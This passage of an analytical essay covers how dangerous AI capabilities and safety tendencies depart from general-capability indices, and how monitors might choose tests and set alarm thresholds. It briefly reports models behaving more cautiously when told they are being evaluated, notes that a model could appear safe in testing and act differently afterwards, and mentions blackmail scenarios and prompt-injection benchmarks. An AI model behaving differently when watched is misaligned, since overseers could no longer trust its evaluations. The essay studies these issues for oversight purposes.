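The similar leads of 5 and 7 months fit Anthropic's account, but a comparison between two later models fits it less well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, says that the model is about as good at AI research as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Opus 5 is also about equal or slightly better on automated biology tests and comparable on many general benchmarks, but it is "substantially behind" Mythos 5 at exploiting software flaws.

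Exploitation skill is the clearest departure from general capability in the published results. A monitor would have overestimated Opus 5's exploitation skill by inferring it from the model's research, biology and general scores, and would have underestimated Mythos 5's by inferring it from Opus 5's results.

Targeted training of Mythos 5 could explain the gap between it and Opus 5 on the exploitation tests, and Anthropic says that Opus 5 received no specific cybersecurity training. If scores on these tests rise steeply with general capability, a modest difference in general capability could also produce the gap. Opus 5 is better at cybersecurity than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, which suggests that general progress improves these skills even without special training.

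Developers can use training to push a model's cybersecurity skill up or down. OpenAI says that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model it trained directly to identify software flaws, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.3-Codex, A Faster ‘Agentic’ Coding Model Built For Long-Running Work*. Anthropic says, in a statement quoted by ITPro, that it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities" while training Opus 4.7. To the extent that this worked, Opus 4.7's general capability score overstates its cybersecurity skill, and further training by someone else might restore that skill.

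Mythos Preview and its successor belong to one model family that people studied closely because it stood out. They show that performance in a dangerous domain can differ greatly from what general capability would predict, but not how often this happens. Estimating the frequency would require running the same cybersecurity tests on many ordinary models, including those that nobody expected to do well.

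### Biology

In the available biology results, Mythos Preview improved less in virology than it did in cybersecurity and command-line work. One reason is that Opus 4.6 had already scored 79% and 91% on the two long tasks, which left little room to improve. The questions with images left more room. Both models scored at least twice the experts' average of 22.1% on them, so the important change may have happened in earlier models.

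The improvement appears larger in tests of practical help. *Claude Mythos Preview*, by hugobowne, cites Anthropic's results from a trial in which virology protocols averaged 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Opus 4.6. That is about a third fewer errors, but a protocol with four critical errors would still fail.

Anthropic also worked with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, on a task in which models predict how well RNA sequences will function and then design better ones. The data had never been published, so Mythos Preview could not have memorised the answers. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people with strong skills in machine learning and biology. Mythos Preview's average over eight attempts was in the top quarter of the human scores for both prediction and design, but it did not beat the best person on either. Anthropic calls this a moderate improvement over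 Opus 4.6.

These results are compatible with biological capability following general capability. In Epoch AI's four-ability index, questions about hazardous biology and chemistry fall on the same axis as graduate-level science. But the tests mostly measure knowledge and planning, and carrying out a plan also requires laboratory skills. Nearly all the figures come from Anthropic's own evaluations of a few models, which provide too little data to estimate a loading or the spread of the residuals.

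Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on the automated biology tests, but Anthropic judges Mythos 5 to be the stronger model in biology because of other evidence. Either the automated tests missed an ability, or the other evidence measured something broader. A residual calculated from the automated scores alone would have been misleading.

Developers' official risk ratings are also too coarse to settle whether dangerous capabilities follow general capability. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) places the model in the "High" category for biology and cybersecurity but not for AI self-improvement. These categories determine which safeguards a model needs. Each one covers a wide range of ability, so a model could be far above its expected level in a domain without changing category.

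### Physical and spatial tasks

Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026), in *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, studied 51 models on 12 benchmarks that test whether models understand where objects are and how they could move, as robots must. The tasks include pointing to an object in a photograph and answering questions about a place shown in a video. The average rank correlation between benchmarks is 0.487, well below the median of 0.73 that Epoch AI found for a more general set. The first principal component explains 55.2% of the variance.

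Navasardyan and Davtyan estimated general capability from nine other benchmarks, in areas such as science questions and document reading. Across 32 models, this estimate correlated at 0.95 with the first component of the physical benchmarks, so the main dimension of spatial ability in this table is almost the same as general capability.

Removing general capability from every physical benchmark reduced the average size of the correlations between them from 0.487 to 0.250. Navasardyan and Davtyan conclude that roughly half the agreement between the benchmarks comes from general capability. The true share may be higher, since the rough calculation used earlier for model size would put it at about two thirds. The 0.250 is also an average of absolute values, and with 51 models that average would be about 0.11 even if the remaining scores were unrelated.

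Three pairs of benchmarks remained strongly correlated after the adjustment. The correlation between two pointing tests fell from 0.86 to 0.80, and the correlation between two tests of visual perception fell from 0.88 to 0.78. The correlation between a test of reasoning for robots and a test of combining several views of a scene fell only from 0.66 to 0.61.

Some of the variation that general capability doesn't explain is therefore systematic. The two pointing tests may agree partly because of their format, since no others ask for a location in an image. The other four tests are multiple-choice, like most tests in the table, so a shared narrower skill is a more likely explanation for those pairs.

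Targeted training can also give a small model strong spatial skills, so monitoring based only on size can underestimate a model. Tencent trained HY-Embodied-0.5 MoT-4B-A2B for spatial tasks, and it ranked sixth of the 51 models on four selected benchmarks, ahead of many much larger ones.

Unexplained variance is harder to interpret for benchmarks with no closely related benchmark in the set. The other eleven benchmarks explained only 32% of the variance in RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, which was the lowest share for any benchmark. Navasardyan and Davtyan acknowledge that noise could be the reason. None of the 12 benchmarks involves a real robot, so the study can't show whether the narrower skills carry over to actions in the physical world.

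### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability is what a model can do, while a tendency is how it usually behaves. A model may be able to help with a cyberattack but refuse to. Anthropic released one model in two forms, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Only Fable 5 has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, so the two can respond very differently to a harmful request.

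General capability and safety behaviour can move in opposite directions. Opus 5 gives more accurate answers overall than Opus 4.8 but states false facts slightly more often. This can happen if a model knows more but is also more willing to guess when it doesn't know. Someone who tracked only accuracy would miss the increase in false statements.

Many safety benchmarks measure a mix of what a model can do and how it tends to behave. *Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?* (Ren et al., 2024) showed that apparent progress in safety can be hard to separate from general capability. If a benchmark rewards knowledge or careful reading, a more capable model will look safer even if its developer did nothing to improve its behaviour.

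*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four safety benchmarks for agents. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell if an agent's recorded actions are unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. The study covered up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, but only 18 had results on the three most widely run benchmarks and only five on AgentDojo.

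What R-Judge measures depends on how it is scored. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, correlated with MMLU at 0.71, so it partly measures general knowledge. The share of safe records that a model correctly recognised correlated with MMLU at only 0.16. The benchmark's official score is an even worse measure of safety, because a program that labelled every record unsafe would get 0.690, a higher score than five of the 21 models with valid results.

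On AgentHarm, a model counts as safe if it attempts a harmful task and fails. The safest of the 18 models by this measure was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with the second-lowest score on GPQA. It may have refused the tasks or been unable to do them. On R-Judge, the same model recognised only 4% of the safe records as safe, the worst result of any model.

Wang and colleagues then compared general knowledge, measured by MMLU and GPQA, with three kinds of behaviour outside the four benchmarks: success at ordinary customer-service tasks, avoidance of blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They later added newer models to the two safety comparisons.

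| Behaviour | Correlation with general knowledge, 2024–25 models | Correlation after adding newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Success at ordinary tasks | 0.60 (20 models) | not repeated |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.08 (21 models) | 0.34 (41 models) |

General knowledge predicted task success much better than it predicted safe behaviour. Among the 2024–25 models, the difference between its correlations with task success and with avoiding blackmail was too large to be due to chance in the choice of models. Its negative correlation with avoiding blackmail almost disappeared among the newer models, where the correlation was 0.07, so these results don't show that more capable models are more likely to blackmail. With samples this small, even the direction of a relationship can change. For example, R-Judge and AgentHarm scores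 had a correlation of −0.64 in the first seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but 0.02 in all 18.

A model's developer mattered more consistently. Among models with similar knowledge scores, differences between developers were associated with about 34% of the variation in avoiding blackmail and 57% of the variation in resisting jailbreaks. These estimates cover seven developers with at least three models each. They are consistent with safe behaviour depending heavily on each company's training choices, but Wang and colleagues did not test the cause.

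Some of the variation in safety scores that knowledge does not explain recurs across tests. In 19 models, AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks after adjusting for MMLU and GPQA (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97). Both tests measure willingness to help with harmful requests, but they use different questions and scoring methods. A monitor who treated AgentHarm residuals as noise would discard information about how a model responds to such requests.

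### Several safety tendencies

There may not be a single general factor for safety. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* collected answers from 192 models to about 5,000 questions on eight safety benchmarks. Among the 134 models with the complete results needed for factor analysis, one factor explained 47% of the variance between them, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. In Haznitrama and colleagues' study of ten capability benchmarks, a single factor explained 75%.

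The three safety factors are strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and caution about requests that are harmful only in context. Strictness and truthfulness are almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01. Strictness and contextual caution correlate at 0.65, and the study can't clearly establish whether two or three factors describe the models better. In either case, a model's refusals are little help in predicting whether its answers are true.

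The strictness factor also combines tests that reward opposite behaviour. Models that did well on two major tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look suspicious (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). If a developer makes a model refuse more of everything, its average safety score may rise or fall depending only on how many tests of each kind the average includes.

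All eight benchmarks measure safety, so the study can't show how closely the three factors follow general capability. It does show how easily a tendency can change without any change to the model. In one experiment, models were told in a prompt that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Their estimated strictness rose by a median of 1.69 on the log-odds scale, enough to raise a refusal rate from 50% to 84% on questions with a slope of 1.

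A model could use the same kind of change to appear safe during a test and behave differently afterwards. The study tested a way to detect this by looking for improbable patterns, such as failing easy questions but passing hard ones. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the method caught at least 90% of runs in which models became more cautious about only some requests. It caught only 35% of runs in which they became more cautious about everything, because their answers looked like those of an ordinary, stricter model. Combined with a comparison to the model's earlier behaviour, the method caught at least 94% of runs of each type. However, all of these models were following a simple prompt, and a model trained to hide its behaviour might be harder to catch.

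## Choosing what a monitoring programme measures

Developers and evaluators already use both general indices and domain tests, but for different decisions. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic uses its own version of the ECI mainly to judge whether AI is speeding up AI research. Under its safety policy, a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because of automation.

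Anthropic judges acceleration by checking whether new models rise above the index's earlier trend and by looking at internal measures of research speed. It judges replacement mostly from its staff's experience of working with the model, but also uses CoBench, a test in which a model must find the causes of engineering problems that Anthropic's staff once solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its researchers would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored less.

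Decisions about weapons and cyberattacks depend on tests specific to those domains. For biology and chemistry, Anthropic uses expert testers, an exercise for teams of biologists, and tests of virology and sequence design. For cybersecurity, it uses four sets of tests on finding or exploiting software flaws.

The index would have been a poor substitute for the cybersecurity tests. Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all of those tests, but its index score is only 1.3 points higher (162.0 against 160.7). That is about five weeks of progress at the earlier rate of 13.6 points a year. Mythos 5 is also better than Opus 5 at exploiting flaws, but scores slightly lower than it on the index (159.5). Index scores are imprecise too. The 95% interval for Mythos 5.1 runs from 158.2 to 169.0, a width equal to more than nine months of progress at that rate.

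A model's general capability can also determine how thoroughly Anthropic tests it. For models that don't advance the frontier, the company may skip expensive studies, such as trials of how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks, because it doesn't expect them to change the risk assessment. It still runs some domain tests on these models. For example, it tested Claude Sonnet 5 for several kinds of risk, although it considers the model less capable than its Opus and Mythos models. Skipping the expensive studies makes sense if dangerous abilities follow general capability, but it could miss such abilities in a small model with specialised training.

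### What outside evaluators and regulators use

METR tested Mythos 5.1 before its release. According to the system card, it first reviewed scores on 212 benchmarks, sent Anthropic a questionnaire and interviewed a member of staff, then ran three tests of its own. Mythos 5.1 was markedly better than earlier models in a contest to train a small language model quickly, but it fell short of experts at open-ended research and at reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. Averaging the three results would have hidden the weaknesses that mattered for this conclusion.

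The general index is more prominent in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth before then. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that growth was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR also studied internal data, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

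Two months earlier, Anthropic had interpreted the same index differently. In its September system card, it described the jump at Mythos Preview as a one-time increase, after which progress continued at the old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says this reading was defensible for the public models but no longer works once unreleased internal models are included. Adding the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The choice of which models to include can therefore matter as much as the choice of benchmarks.

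METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show why an overall judgment needs several kinds of evidence. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) covers the August report. In it, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

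The EU's AI Act uses general measures to identify models that need closer attention. As adopted in 2024, it lets regulators assess "high impact capabilities" using tools including "indicators and benchmarks", and it presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act doesn't name a benchmark or set a passing score. Developers of models in the systemic-risk category must then assess particular risks. For example, Anthropic's framework for complying with the Act and a similar California law has separate risk tiers for cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

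### The case for a small panel

A small panel of tests needs few resources, so a monitor can run it often. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that the developers of Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 reported results on 40 and 43 benchmarks at release, and that developers run the same tests many more times during training. With five tests instead of 40, a monitor could check several versions of a model before its release.

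Frequent measurements could also quickly reveal a change in the pace of progress. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling in speed within two to three months. The simulations assumed one sudden change, though, and a gradual acceleration would be harder to detect. In real data, two measures of progress both sped up in 2024, but by different amounts. Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90% in April, while METR's time horizons accelerated by 40% in October.

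A fixed panel also makes models easier to compare, and averaging its tests reduces noise. If five tests each have an independent random error of 3 points, their average has an error of 3/√5, or about 1.3 points. Kearns makes the same argument for combining several flawed tests of mathematics.

Averaging scores across tests doesn't remove errors that the tests share. If a developer has trained its model on the answer format that all the tests use, all the scores will be too high. Comparisons between averages are also unreliable when they come from different sets of tests. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put Mythos Preview on trend on Epoch AI's public index, but Anthropic's version of the index put it well above trend.

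The larger problem is that these advantages only help a panel measure general capability. A more precise estimate of general capability would not have revealed the gap in exploitation skill between Opus 5 and Mythos 5. A small panel is still valuable because a monitor can use the resources it saves to test models in dangerous domains.

### The case for breadth

Mistakes matter more in some domains than in others. Underestimating a model by ten points on a reading test does little harm, but the same mistake on a test of cyberattacks could lead a developer to release the model without safeguards. Choosing probes by their typical error gives both mistakes equal weight.

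New training methods can also change which skills improve together. Epoch AI warns that the recent acceleration may be less general than its headline figures suggest. Programming and mathematics are natural targets for reinforcement learning, and tasks whose answers are harder to check may not have improved as quickly. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) makes a similar point about METR's evidence, much of which comes from tasks with clear answers. A panel made up of such tests could overstate progress on other kinds of task. It could also miss progress in the next domain developers choose to train, and its relationship to any untested domain is unknown.

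But adding a test for a domain doesn't guarantee useful information about it. In one of Anthropic's biology tests, models design DNA fragments meant to get past the screening of companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic plans to retire the test because it doubts that the scores show whether the designs would work. The automatic grading can reject valid approaches and pass designs that would fail. In a test of online influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range Anthropic associates with its higher risk tier, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test may be too easy and its targets were simulated people.

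Each additional test can also produce false alarms, and a long list of poor tests could use up the budget for a few good ones. The evidence therefore supports using a small panel of tests for general capability and thorough direct tests for the few domains where missing an ability would be most harmful. It is less clear how much testing the other domains need.

### A combined procedure

The procedure below is inferred from the evidence on prediction errors, dangerous capabilities and measurement noise. No published study appears to have tested it as a whole.

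1. Estimate the model's general capability with an index, and include unreleased models in the trend where developers allow it.
2. Run a probe set chosen for how well it predicts the domains that matter to the monitor.
3. Predict the model's scores on the remaining tests, with an interval for each.
4. Run every test whose prediction is unreliable. This includes new tests, tests with no closely related benchmark, and tests where the interval contains a score that would require action.
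5. Test high-consequence domains directly, whatever the predictions are.
6. Choose some of the remaining domains at random and test those too.
7. Investigate scores far above their predictions, first by repeating the test and then with a parallel test.
8. Refit the index and the predictions when developers introduce a new kind of model or training.

Suppose a monitor has 40 tests. It runs five as probes and six because they cover high-consequence domains. Of the other 29, it runs the nine whose scores can't be predicted reliably and four picked at random from the remaining 20. That makes 24 tests and leaves 16 unused. If the 90% prediction intervals are accurate and misses are equally common in both directions, an average of 0.8 of the 16 skipped scores would be above their intervals.

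The third and fourth steps save the most money on models that score far below a danger line. In the earlier example, the monitor acts at 60%. BenchPress's interval around a prediction of 50% extends above 60%, so the monitor should run that test. An interval of the same width around a prediction of 30% ends at about 44%, so the monitor can reasonably skip the test.

The random tests check the predictions. A random sample of domains can show how often ordinary models have surprising abilities, which the Mythos results can't. Developers also have a hard time preparing for tests that the monitor hasn't chosen yet.

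The sample is too small to protect against a surprise in one particular model. A monitor that tests four of 20 domains has only a 20% chance of picking the right one. It is better at finding lasting changes. If models in general have become much better in one domain, the chance that the monitor tests it at least once in 12 models is

1 − 0.8¹² = 93%

A run of unsurprising results would provide only modest reassurance. After 48 random tests without a large surprise, the true rate of large surprises could still be as high as 6% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). At that rate, if surprises were independent, the chance of at least one among the 16 skipped tests would be 63%.

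### Setting the alarm

The seventh step requires a rule for when a residual is large enough to investigate. Errors vary greatly between models and benchmarks, so the monitor should first divide each residual by the expected standard deviation of that prediction's error. A result of 2 then means the score is two standard deviations above its prediction.

Suppose a monitor tests 20 domains and the residuals are normally distributed. The chance that an ordinary residual exceeds 2 is 2.3%, so the expected number of false alarms per model is

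20 × 0.0228 = 0.46

With an alarm threshold of 3, the chance of a false alarm is 0.135% per domain, and the expected number per model falls to 0.03. A monitor that tests 50 models a year would then get one or two false alarms, instead of about 23 at the lower threshold. These averages hold even if the residuals in different domains are correlated, although the false alarms would then come in clusters.

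The stricter rule misses more real jumps. The table shows the chance of detecting a jump of two, three or four standard deviations when ordinary variation can raise or lower the measured score. The last row adds a second test, on the assumption that its random errors are independent of those in the first.

| Alarm rule | False alarms per model | Jump of 2 detected | Jump of 3 detected | Jump of 4 detected |
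|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual above 2 | 0.46 | 50% | 84% | 98% |
| Residual above 3 | 0.03 | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| Above 2 on the test and on a parallel test | 0.01 | 25% | 71% | 96% |

A low threshold followed by a second test produces fewer false alarms and detects more real jumps than a single high threshold, and it requires fewer than one extra test for every two ordinary models. The advantage is smaller if some of the ordinary variation repeats from one test to the next. If the residuals on the two tests correlate at 0.5, about 0.08 alarms per model would remain after the second test, but many of these would reflect a modest strength in the tested domain, which the monitor may want to know about anyway.

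Real residuals probably include more extreme values than a normal distribution does. Under the heavier-tailed Student's t distribution used earlier, an alarm threshold of 3 would produce about 0.14 false alarms per model, five times as many as under the normal distribution. A threshold of 2 would produce about 0.41, slightly fewer than under the normal distribution. A monitor should therefore set its thresholds using the errors it has observed.

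For the most dangerous domains, the monitor needs an absolute threshold as well as a residual. If a model's general capability predicts that it can carry out a serious cyberattack and it can, the residual is zero, so a trigger based on the residual alone would not flag the danger.

### When a predictable test is worth running

A test can be worth its cost even when its score is usually easy to predict. Let p be the chance that a model has crossed a danger line although its predicted score is below it. Let d be the chance that the test would detect this, and L the harm that detection would prevent. The test is worth running for this purpose alone if

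p × d × L > cost of the test

Suppose a test costs $10,000 and detects 80% of crossings. In the earlier example where the general factor explains 80% of the variance, a model one standard deviation below the line has about a 1% chance of having crossed it. The test is worth running if detection would prevent more than $1.25 million of harm. For a model half a standard deviation below the line, the chance is 13% and the break-even point falls to about $96,000. A serious cyberattack could easily cost more than either amount.

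The calculation assumes that the monitor or developer would act on the result. Anthropic already treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons and applies the corresponding safeguards, so another high score on a test of that ability would change little. A test of whether the model can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons is more valuable, because Anthropic has concluded that Mythos 5.1 can't yet replace them.

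Running a test also provides information that a predicted score can't. Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out that it can show how a model handles new kinds of data and whether the model may have seen the questions before. New results are also needed to check later predictions. If a monitor stopped running a test because its scores were predictable, it would have no new scores to show when the predictions stopped working. Filling the gaps with predicted scores would make the failure even harder to notice, because those scores would always agree with the factors used to predict them.

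### Developers who train for the panel

A fixed panel gives developers an incentive to raise their scores on it, whether or not other abilities improve. Epoch AI acknowledges that this can make the ECI overestimate some models. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively, which would make the gap between open and proprietary models look smaller than it is. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had optimised its models' training for tasks like the language-model training contest. Selective reporting can have a similar effect, and Kearns cites evidence that it has distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena.

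Inflated panel scores can hide an unexpected and dangerous capability in another domain. Suppose a model's uninflated panel scores predict 40% on a cybersecurity test, with a standard deviation of 6.7 points for the prediction error. If the model actually scores 55%, it is 2.2 standard deviations above the prediction, which triggers an alarm set at 2. If training for the panel had raised the prediction to 50%, the same result would be only 0.7 standard deviations above it and would not trigger the alarm.

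A developer might also prefer a lower panel score if a high one meant more testing or stricter rules. It could lower its score by choosing weak settings for the tests or leaving out its best internal model. A monitor that runs the panel itself, with access to the strongest version of the model, would be harder to mislead.

Private questions and regular changes to the panel would make the tests harder to target. Changing every test at once would break the comparison with older models, but the monitor can avoid this by replacing one or two at a time and running the old and new tests on some of the same models. The method behind the ECI can then place both sets of tests on one scale.
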